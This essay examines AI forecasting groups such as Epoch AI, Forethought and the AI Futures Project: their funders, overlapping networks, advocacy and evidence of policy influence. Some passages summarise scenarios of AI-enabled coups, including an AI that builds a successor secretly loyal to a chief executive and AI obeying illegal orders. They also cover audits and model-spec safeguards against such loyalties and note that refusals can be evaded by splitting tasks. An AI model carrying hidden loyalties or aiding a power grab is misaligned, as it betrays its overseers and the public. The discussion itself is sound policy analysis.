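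The project's staff list their outside interests on the scenario's About page. Eli Lifland co-founded and advises Sage, which makes interactive explanations of AI and was due $170,000 from the same round. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Jonas Vollmer, the chief operating officer, also helps manage Macroscopic Ventures, a combined AI venture fund and charitable foundation. According to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Macroscopic makes for-profit investments in the areas it cares about, so Vollmer works for both a group that forecasts the AI industry and a fund that invests in it.

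Kokotajlo's own history, however, makes it hard to accuse him of tailoring forecasts for pay. In a comment on the fundraising page, Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, mentioned Kokotajlo's reputation as a whistleblower who tried to give up large amounts of money when he left OpenAI. That history doesn't rule out a bias toward alarm. According to the bulletin, Tallinn's priorities include efforts to restrict AI, and a group that concluded there was little to fear would have a harder time getting his support.

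### A small circle of colleagues

The three groups are separate organizations, but people, praise and numbers pass between them.

| | Epoch AI and Forethought | Epoch AI and AI Futures | Forethought and AI Futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal roles | Davidson is on Epoch's board | Kokotajlo advises Epoch | None known |
| Draft readers for *AI 2027* | | JS Denain, who co-wrote a paper with Epoch | MacAskill, Hadshar and Finnveden |
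| Published praise | | Lifland for Epoch | Kokotajlo for Forethought |
| Use of each other's work | Forethought's newsletter cites Epoch's capabilities index | AI Futures put the index into its timelines model | AI Futures cites Davidson's earlier model |
| Shared donor | Tallinn | Tallinn | Tallinn |

Two of Epoch's four board members in January 2026, Davidson and Ajeya Cotra, had worked at Open Philanthropy, now Epoch's main donor. Carl Shulman gave Epoch $100,000 and read a draft of *AI 2027*. He is also one of the early writers Forethought cites as proof that research like its own is worthwhile.

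Forethought quotes four people on its fundraising page. The first, Kokotajlo, says he would probably want to work there if he weren't at the AI Futures Project. The second is the Longview officer who handles AI grants. The third, Joe Carlsmith, used to work at Open Philanthropy and is now at Anthropic. He belongs to a cluster of thinkers whose influence on Forethought worried one of its own researchers. The fourth, Nanda, read a draft of *AI 2027* and gave the AI Futures Project a token donation.

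These people know the work well and presumably mean what they say, but adding their opinions together can overstate the evidence. Suppose a reader would praise a good report 80% of the time and a weak one 40% of the time. Praise from that reader doubles the odds that the report is good, and praise from three such readers who judged it separately multiplies the odds by eight. If all three relied on the same arguments and on each other's opinions, their praise might do little more than double the odds. Praise from a friend who would have praised the report either way doesn't change the odds.

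Shared numbers cause the same problem less obviously. Lifland told Epoch that his team used its capabilities index to estimate the recent rate of software progress for a new forecasting model. In Forethought's newsletter, Tillman (2026) links to Epoch's trend for the same index when he argues that giving models more computing time has probably sped up AI progress. Someone who reads all three groups may think each found rapid progress independently, although they share one measurement. If Epoch's index is wrong, so are parts of the other two arguments. Epoch in turn lists *AI 2027* among its notable citations for 2025, alongside the Federal Reserve and the International Energy Agency.

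Even the International AI Safety Report, a large assessment backed by many governments, draws on this circle. Its writing group includes Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought and Anson Ho of Epoch (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). Two other members, Philip Fox and Rishi Bommasani, had supplied testimonials for Epoch's 2025 impact report. But the group also includes Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, a leading critic of the view that AI will soon transform everything. A claim that both he and Davidson have approved deserves more trust than one that only Davidson's colleagues have approved.

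The usual defence of this overlap, as with refereeing, is that the field is too small to avoid it. Using Epoch's data is also sensible when nobody else collects it. The defence is a good reason not to treat overlap as a sign of dishonesty, but support from colleagues is still not independent confirmation. If independent confirmation is that rare, readers should be less confident in the conclusions.

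Praise is stronger evidence when it comes from people who would have been glad to find fault. The AI Futures Project mentions a positive reaction to *AI 2027* from Dean Ball, a policy writer it describes as having dissimilar views. Abigail Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI told Epoch that Epoch was "highly trusted by all camps" in federal policy circles, and that people there didn't suspect it of motivated reasoning. Her remarks are weaker evidence than a survey of Washington staff would be, because Epoch surveyed people who, by its own description, benefit from its work, and chose which remarks to print.

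### Epoch's refusal to take sides

Olvera's remark shows what Epoch hopes to gain by staying out of policy. Epoch doesn't lobby or recommend policies, and says its staff disagree about whether advancing AI will be good for the world. It will, however, explain what a policy would do. For example, it might estimate how many developers a rule would cover at a given threshold of training computation, and add that keeping the number small would require raising the threshold. Such an answer can help a legislator a lot without revealing what Epoch would prefer.

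This arrangement seems good for a group that mainly supplies data. People who want to restrict AI and people who want to speed it up can use the same chart without wondering whether Epoch chose the start date to suit a campaign. It also suits Epoch's business, since AI companies and the governments that might regulate them would both hesitate to hire a group that openly opposed them.

An institute can be neutral about policy and still affect it. Epoch accepts that some of its projects speed up AI development and others slow it down, and says it chooses them to improve public understanding. Contributors who felt betrayed over FrontierMath thought that the decision to build the test had consequences of its own. A choice of topics can also favor one side. Google DeepMind commissioned *AI in 2030*, in which Epoch found that the obstacles to continued growth in AI were likely surmountable. That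 conclusion may well be right, but an AI company would also welcome it.

Epoch's neutrality on policy also has a drawback, because its staff may know more than almost anyone about how fast computing power is growing and where it is. If some of them have concluded from this that a particular law would be useless or urgent, the public would benefit from hearing why. They can write as individuals, but Epoch leaves policy recommendations to people who often know the evidence less well.

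### From forecast to advocacy in "AI 2040"

The AI Futures Project has taken the opposite course. Its 2025 fundraising page proposed a new ending to *AI 2027* in which the American government responds wisely, with a "playbook" for officials. That proposal grew into *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the project released in July 2026.

The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years. It believes they have no adequate plan for controlling such systems and that whoever leads the race won't have enough of a lead to slow down safely. Even if a company kept control, a handful of people would command the world's only superintelligent workforce for some months and could use it to take over. The project suspects that the heads of the leading companies understand this and carry on because each thinks a rival would be worse. It decided not to recommend a lesser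 evil with such a high chance of ending in extinction or dictatorship, and instead described what it would like to happen.

In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, about a year before AI research would otherwise have become fully automated. The deal requires companies to make all AI research public. This lets governments see what everyone is doing and enforce limits, and lets dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, so none can dominate. The countries also enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", a term that echoes nuclear deterrence and presumably means that each side could destroy the other's AI data centers if the deal broke down. AI keeps improving under these limits, the economy grows enormously, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The supplements include discussions of verification, covert projects and four alternative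 plans.

The paper predicts what would happen if the two governments adopted the plan, but it doesn't predict that they will. The argument depends mostly on these predictions, because the plan is only worth adopting if it would have roughly the effects described. Nobody can check whether the predictions are accurate unless the governments first make the deal.

Semafor reported that people who favor faster AI development had criticized the plan as further doom-mongering. Semafor's columnist disagreed, since the scenario includes more than enough AI to produce record growth, but he found that it read "a bit like a fairy tale" in which leaders set aside politics and greed. He also thought its optimism might persuade people better than fear. Kokotajlo answered that the goal was careful analysis, not persuasion. He expected to annoy a lot of people through clumsy framing, and hoped that savvier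 people would turn the ideas into something compelling.

The reader who asked, below the AI Futures Project's launch post, why the government wouldn't take over the AI companies also had a broader objection. The plan assumes that by 2028 politicians will see AI and the rivalry with China as one problem, as AI safety researchers do. The reader thought most politicians treat them as separate issues, and saw a dilemma. If leaders come to believe that superintelligence is near and extremely dangerous, they are unlikely to let private companies run it, as the plan proposes. If they don't believe it, they have no reason to make a deal with China. The first half of the dilemma is somewhat overstated, because governments do let private firms handle dangerous technology under strict supervision, as with nuclear power. But the reader is right that the plan depends on a political change it mostly assumes.

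Since then the group has moved further into ordinary policy work. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published "How to pace the US frontier", a set of tentative proposals for domestic AI regulation, and on September 30 Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee. This makes his denial of persuasion hard to take at face value. *AI 2040* itself says that its authors "wish to advocate for something that is actually good", and that it can happen if enough people do the same.

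Open advocacy has advantages. Readers know what the authors want and can allow for it, whereas an institute that claims to be neutral may have hidden leanings. Officials who already believe that AI is dangerous need options more than another warning. The authors also exposed their own proposal to detailed criticism, which few advocates do.

Supporting an urgent treaty mainly hurts the credibility of the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Anyone who wants such a treaty has a motive to find that superintelligence is close, so critics can now dismiss an early date as campaigning. The civil servants in Doberstein's experiment trusted advocacy groups and think tanks less than universities, and some officials may now see the AI Futures Project as an advocacy group.

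So far the dates don't fit that suspicion very well. During 2025, Kokotajlo made his median date for AGI two years later, while the group was already working on its policy ideas. An advocate bending forecasts to suit a cause would have resisted that change. He moved the date somewhat earlier again in 2026. The group could guard against the suspicion by publishing an outside forecaster's dates beside its own at each update, as it did with FutureSearch's for *AI 2027*.

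Forethought stands between the other two. It takes no official position, but it raises money partly to turn its ideas into policy, and Stefan Torges, its head of strategic initiatives, develops proposals against AI-enabled coups. Its reports usually end in recommendations, so readers can see what the authors want. Forethought has not told readers who its two founding donors were, but it could name them if they agreed.

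## Signs that AI companies and governments use the work

All three groups hope their publications will lead AI companies and governments to act differently, or at least with better information. There are four kinds of evidence for this. The weakest is that someone with power has seen the work. The next is that an official or company document cites it. Stronger still is that someone uses it as an input, for instance by putting one of Epoch's growth rates into a forecast. The strongest is that the company or government would have made a different decision without it.

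Evidence that a paper has reached one level does not show that it has reached the next. A minister can attend a briefing and ignore it, a writer can cite a paper to support a conclusion they had already drawn, and an analyst can use a figure in a report that nobody acts on.

| Example | Highest level with public evidence | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind and the Rosetta Stone method | Input | A DeepMind researcher, quoted by Epoch |
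| *AI in 2030*, which DeepMind commissioned | Seen | Epoch |
| The AI Futures Project's talk at OpenAI | Seen | The AI Futures Project |
| Forethought's advice to companies on model behavior | Probably input | Forethought |
| Epoch's briefings in Washington and London | Seen | Epoch |
| Epoch's work for the EU AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute | Probably input | Epoch |
| Federal Reserve and International Energy Agency publications | Cited | Epoch, which lists them by title |
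| Vice President Vance and *AI 2027* | Seen | Vance |

None of these examples comes with public evidence of a changed decision.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

The best-documented use by an AI company involves the Rosetta Stone method, which puts AI models on one scale even if they were given different tests. In Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026), Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, writes that the company uses the method to understand its internal models and that this supports "a wide variety of decision-making". His colleagues were also trying to extend it to forecast dangerous capabilities, though he didn't yet know whether they would use the result.

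This is better evidence than ordinary praise, because Shah works at the company, describes a specific use and admits he is unsure about a second. But DeepMind commissioned the paper and its researchers co-wrote it. That makes it more believable that DeepMind uses the method, and less clear how much Epoch added, since those researchers could perhaps have built something similar alone. Shah also doesn't name a decision that the scores affected. They might have led DeepMind to delay a release or run an extra safety test, or they might have confirmed what its staff already thought.

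DeepMind also commissioned *AI in 2030*, in which Epoch estimated how much computing power, electricity and training data companies would need to keep AI progress on its recent trend until 2030. Epoch also projected what AI might be able to do by then in software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction. Such estimates are useful to a company that builds data centers, but a company might also pay for a public report mainly so that other people will read it. Epoch doesn't describe what DeepMind did with the report.

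In the same year, DeepMind and xAI each paid Epoch for an in-depth evaluation of a model's mathematical ability. Payment is a better sign of interest than a compliment, but it doesn't show whether either company changed its model afterwards or only wanted an outside assessment.

The evidence from OpenAI is weaker. Kokotajlo and colleagues mention in one line that the AI Futures Project gave a talk there, without saying how many staff came or how they responded. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, so an invitation isn't very surprising.

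The audience at OpenAI probably knew the main idea already. In *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), an interview for a law and policy podcast, Kokotajlo said that the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had set out to build superintelligence, and that people inside the companies had been arguing for years about whether it would bring utopia or extinction. He thought a concrete story of how it would all fit together was missing. If he is right, a talk at OpenAI could still help staff notice gaps in their own expectations.

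### From a report on coups to advice for companies

Forethought's work on coups is easier to trace from an idea to an attempt to change company practice. It starts from the fact that even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) cite the 1991 Soviet coup, when the plotters ordered a special forces unit to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was sheltering. The commanders refused, and the coup collapsed. If AI systems did those soldiers' jobs, the outcome would depend on their training.

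The scenarios in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) show how the danger of a coup could build up before anyone plans one. In one, military officials buy robots to replace soldiers during a standoff with a rival power. They have the robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but in the rush nobody settles which comes first, so the robots will sometimes carry out an illegal order. In another, a company builds an AI to replace its senior engineers. Some engineers want it to have ethical limits, but managers overrule them because limits would slow the work. The AI will then follow any order that isn't illegal, which could include an order to make the next AI secretly loyal to the chief executive. That next AI would help build its successor, and the hidden loyalty could eventually reach systems that an army buys.

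Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend several safeguards for AI companies. The most direct is for each company's model spec, the document that describes how its AI should behave, to prohibit helping with coups. They also recommend that AI systems that do AI research refuse to insert secret loyalties. Audits for such loyalties should cover the models, training data and code, and a company's security should be strong enough to stop its own senior executives from tampering. They want governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure that no single person commands enough of it to stage a coup. They concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards while taking control, though removing them might at least alert other people.

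Stefan Torges, Forethought's Head of Strategic Initiatives, works to get such ideas adopted. Forethought describes this as finding particular people who can take an idea forward and helping them do it. Besides his policy proposals on coups, he works on technical plans for detecting secret loyalties. He also tries to get companies' security staff to prioritize system integrity, meaning protecting an AI from hidden tampering as well as from theft. Forethought's plans for 2026 included handing its work on military command structures to organizations better placed to pursue it.

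Forethought also reports advising companies on their model specs, but it doesn't name the companies or identify any sentence that changed as a result. Its publications give some idea of what the advice might contain. *What should go in a model spec?* considers the reasons a company should weigh when deciding, for example, whether its AI should report a user to help prevent an extreme concentration of power.

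One of MacAskill and Davidson's examples shows why the wording matters. A general tells an AI to build a new regiment that is loyal only to him and able to break the law. The AI itself obeys the law, but no rule forbids it from creating AI systems that don't, so it does as he asks. A differently trained AI recognizes the plan, refuses and alerts someone.

The main objection, which the two authors raise themselves, is that competition will decide how AI behaves. Armies and customers may prefer an AI that does what they tell it, and a determined user can often get around a refusal by splitting the task into innocent-looking parts. The authors reply that the market has little influence on how an AI acts in very rare events, since few customers would leave a company because its AI refuses to help with a coup. This reply is convincing for ordinary customers but less so for an army choosing between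 suppliers, because a general may see any chance of refusal as a defect.

### How much Anthropic's rules resemble the proposals

Anthropic has published two documents that overlap with Forethought's recommendations. One is its constitution for Claude, the company's equivalent of a model spec. The other is its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of safety goals last updated in October 2026.

| Forethought's proposal, April 2025 | Nearest public step by Anthropic |
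|---|---|
| Model specs forbid helping with coups | Claude must never take part in catastrophic forms of power-seeking |
| Auditors search models, training data and code for secret loyalties | Anthropic checked a sample of training data against the constitution, but stopped doing so routinely because existing reviews already caught everything the check found |
| Security holds even against senior executives | By January 2027, central records of all critical AI development, which AI will search for suspicious behavior by insiders |
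| Several independent groups can use the most capable systems | Outside evaluators get deeper access than usual |

The first row is the closest match. The ban on power-seeking is a hard constraint, so Claude may not weigh it against other goals. Anthropic also says in the constitution that a fully obedient AI would be dangerous, because its good behavior would depend on the intentions of the people in charge, including those at Anthropic. Forethought has the same concern about an AI workforce loyal to one leader.

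The other matches are looser. Anthropic's monitoring goal covers insiders in general and doesn't single out senior executives, whom Forethought considers the greatest danger. Outside evaluators can inspect Anthropic's models, but that doesn't give them a powerful AI of their own, and Forethought wanted to prevent any small group from having exclusive use of the best systems. Anthropic doesn't mention Forethought in the roadmap and gives ordinary reasons for the monitoring, such as preventing theft and sabotage.

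Joe Carlsmith may connect Forethought and Anthropic more directly than any document does. He wrote significant parts of Claude's constitution, and he says on Forethought's donation page that he is especially excited about the coups report. He could easily have brought its ideas to Anthropic. But if Lizka is right about his influence on her colleagues at Forethought, they may have gotten the ideas from him first.

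The companies also influence Forethought. MacAskill and Davidson begin their paper by crediting Claude's constitution and OpenAI's model spec with drawing attention to AI character. The fear of a small group controlling powerful AI also predates the coups report, which was published in April 2025. Twelve days earlier, *AI 2027* had described an ending in which a committee of company leaders and government officials, including the president, controls superintelligence.

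If there was an 80% chance that Anthropic would have banned catastrophic power-seeking without Forethought's help, the coups report could have raised that chance by at most 20 percentage points, however closely the final rule resembles the report. Outsiders don't know the real figure, and the people who wrote the rule may not either.

Timing can mislead in the same way. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published proposals on pacing the American AI frontier, and in October Anthropic set a goal of publishing policy options for controlling the pace of AI development. Anthropic may have read the proposals, or both groups may have reacted to how quickly AI was improving.

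### Briefings, consultations and citations

Epoch has the most visible contact with governments. In 2025 it briefed Capitol Hill staff, the British government's AI directorate, and members of the US Congress at an Aspen Institute conference. It also took part in the first meeting of the British technology ministry's AI Energy Council. These events show that officials heard from Epoch, but they are weak evidence that officials used its work, because a group that wants to be useful will readily give briefings. Epoch has published no account of what the officials asked or did next.

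Epoch's consultations for the EU AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute are probably stronger evidence. Epoch lists both among its paid engagements, and an office that pays for advice on a particular question usually needs an answer. The AI Office supervises companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and the Security Institute tests advanced models, so both could use Epoch's data directly. But the questions and answers aren't public, and Epoch's list doesn't show whether officials built a rule around its advice or rejected it.

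The summary of Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report* claims "a direct impact on government policies". Further down, the report lists consultations and collaborations with the British technology ministry and the European Commission's research center, a ministry paper that discusses Epoch's work, and written evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into language models. These show real interest, but Epoch doesn't name a policy that any of them changed. Epoch was also advising the ministry that discussed its work, so the ministry's paper isn't independent evidence that outsiders had found the work themselves.

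A 2023 Epoch project shows what better evidence might look like. A US executive order required companies to report AI models trained on biological data if their training computation exceeded a threshold. Epoch checked its database and found one protein model above the threshold. It also found that the order was unclear about models trained on a mixture of biological and other data. Epoch could have made a good case that it changed a decision if officials had then rewritten the definition and cited its analysis as the reason, but it reports no such revision.

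For 2025, Epoch lists mentions in *Energy and AI*, a report by the International Energy Agency, and in *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, an article in a series written by Federal Reserve staff. The subjects suggest why the authors would need Epoch, since few other public sources count AI models or measure the computing power behind them. But a citation may supply only one fact in an introduction, or the conclusion may depend on it. One test is whether the main point would still hold if Epoch's figure were wrong by half. If it would, the citation shows little more than that the author knew and trusted Epoch.

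Epoch's data sometimes reaches a government through another think tank. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center told Epoch that he and his colleagues had relied heavily on its database of computing clusters for a report on Germany's AI computing strategy. They used it to compare Germany's capacity with the rest of the world, and the report then informed conversations with senior German policymakers. Fox helped write the report, so he can vouch for its use of the database, but only the policymakers know whether the comparison affected what they did.

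Kokotajlo appeared as a witness before a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. Unlike a private briefing, this required him to answer questions on the record. The invitation shows that senators or their staff thought he was worth hearing, but not that they accepted his forecast, since committees often invite witnesses who disagree with each other.

### What Vance took from "AI 2027"

Vice President JD Vance is the most senior known reader of any of this work. On May 15, 2025, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat released a podcast interview with Kokotajlo about *AI 2027*, titled *An Interview With the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Interesting Times, 2025). That weekend Douthat interviewed Vance in Rome, where both men were attending Pope Leo XIV's inaugural Mass (Catholic News Agency, 2025).

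Discussing AI in an interview, Vance said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," and added that he hadn't listened to the podcast. Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted this part of the interview in *AI #117*. Vance didn't give the paper's title, but given the timing, he almost certainly meant *AI 2027*. His statement is good evidence that he read it, since he volunteered this in public.

He doesn't seem to have adopted its forecast. In the same interview he expected relatively slow change and thought AI would mostly make workers more productive, citing bank tellers, whose numbers grew after cash machines arrived. He worried more about teenagers forming attachments to chatbots, and about a world where computer security no longer works and AI disrupts communications in space. Kokotajlo and his colleagues describe AI taking over its own research within about two years, which is hard to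 reconcile with slow change.

Douthat also asked whether the US government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI. American politicians had been making the same argument for years, but *AI 2027* may also have influenced his answer, since a race with China is central to the paper. Mowshowitz was pleasantly surprised that Vance was taking the question seriously at all.

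Later accounts have slightly overstated the link. In July 2026 the Croatian news site tportal, drawing on *The Washington Post*, reported that Vance had read *AI 2027* and that all of it seriously worried him. In the interview, his remark about being worried followed the comments on computer security and space, and he mentioned the paper just afterwards. He could have had the paper in mind as well as those topics, but he didn't say that it had caused his worry.

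Vance was still uneasy about AI more than a year later, when he told a Christian podcaster that some uses of it had a "really, really weird spiritual dark energy", according to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026). Axios contrasted this with the Trump administration's support for deregulation and new data centers. Vance's concern was partly about people treating AI as a person, which isn't the danger Kokotajlo had warned about. The public record shows that the vice president read the scenario and worries about AI, but it contains no evidence that reading it caused his worry or that either changed the administration's policy.

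Kokotajlo told *The Washington Post*, according to tportal, that a US president will one day panic about AI, and that he hopes ideas like those in *AI 2040* will already be part of the public debate by then. He may therefore not expect quick results. If influence works this way, being read by officials matters more than its low place on the scale suggests. Such influence would also be very hard to trace, because an official in a crisis might use a familiar idea without remembering its source.

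### The routes that ideas take

Vance's case shows one common route, in which a written report and a podcast support each other. *AI 2027* was long, but its authors could explain it in an hour to people who would never have opened it. They appeared on the *New York Times* technology podcast *Hard Fork*, on the conservative host Glenn Beck's show and on Lawfare's podcast, which reach different audiences. Even an interviewer may not have read the whole report. Lawfare's host, a law professor, said he had listened to part of it while running.

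Davidson explained the coups report on podcasts. AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview aimed at listeners who follow technical AI safety research, came out in August, four months after the report. He also discussed the report on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. Forethought reports that its research was one of the main influences on 80,000 Hours' new ranking of the world's most pressing problems, which puts extreme concentration of power second. The ranking may matter to AI companies because some of the people who follow 80,000 Hours' advice go on to work for them.

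The work reaches officials faster through journalists, since officials see its figures in the newspaper. On its *For press* page, Epoch AI offers data, background and on-the-record expert comment, and promises that staff will try to answer within a few hours. A reporter on a deadline can't wait for a referee or a long interview, so a group that replies the same afternoon with a clear chart has a large advantage. In 2025 Epoch counted 107 notable mentions in media and reports, about twice as many as the year before.

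Newsletters can reach a small but influential audience. After hearing about Vance, Mowshowitz wrote that he writes some pieces for a particular group, and sometimes for a single person. He also quoted the writer Patrick McKenzie, who argued that senior politicians and their staff will read something about AI anyway, so people with good ideas should try to supply it. By his account, Ivanka Trump had read Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*.

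People also bring ideas with them when they change jobs. Carlsmith's move to Anthropic, which he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, put someone who knew and admired Forethought's work in a position to help shape an AI model's behavior. The move also created a conflict of interest. A commenter asked why he felt comfortable accepting shares in the company, since he might lose a great deal of money if he concluded that training or releasing a model was unsafe.

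Moves from AI companies to research institutes help too. Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI, for example, gave him contacts and a sense of how such companies work. Other researchers have moved mainly between nonprofits. Rose Hadshar, the coups report's third author, was a project manager at the Future of Humanity Institute and then did contract research for Open Philanthropy and others, according to her Forethought staff page. Such moves spread ideas quickly among people who already agree, but much more slowly to government ministries.

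### What the audience figures and testimonials can support

The organizations count their own audiences, and each chooses a different measure.

| Organization | Audience figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Almost 1 million visitors to the *AI 2027* site | A few weeks in 2025 |
| Epoch AI | 987,000 active website users | 2025 |
| Epoch AI | 10,300 newsletter subscribers | January 2026 |
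| Forethought | More than 100,000 views of its research | Roughly its first year |
| Forethought | 140,000 YouTube views of one interview with MacAskill | Since release |

Stories and conversations clearly reach more people than reports do. One story seems to have attracted about as many people in a few weeks as Epoch's whole website did in a year, and a single interview with MacAskill had more views than Forethought claims for all of its research. These comparisons are only rough because visitors, users and views are different measures.

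Epoch has the best evidence of practical use, probably because other people can reuse separate parts of its work. An analyst can put a growth rate into a spreadsheet, and an engineer can apply a method to a model that nobody outside the company has seen. *AI 2027* went viral and may change readers' minds, but it is much harder to say how else anyone would use it.

Epoch selected its own testimonials, so they need similar care. Most of the ten people quoted are researchers at think tanks, universities and other nonprofits. Only Shah works for an AI company, and none works for a government. Officials often can't endorse an outside group, so their absence doesn't show that they find Epoch unhelpful, but it means readers have only other researchers' impressions of what officials think. Several of the ten describe using Epoch's work as an input, but none describes a decision that would have gone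 differently without it.

In its next survey, Epoch could ask respondents to name one decision they made this year that they would have made differently without its work. Many would leave the question blank, and Epoch could publish how many did. Forethought could ask the companies it advises to confirm one change, even if they wouldn't discuss the rest. Private advice may be the most effective thing either group does, but outsiders currently have to take its existence, quality and results on trust.

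Even better evidence of use wouldn't show that the work is right. The dates in *AI 2027* and the scores on FrontierMath both spread widely before anyone corrected the errors behind them. Officials who regularly rely on a source can spread its mistakes as easily as its findings, particularly when other documents cite the officials' own reports.
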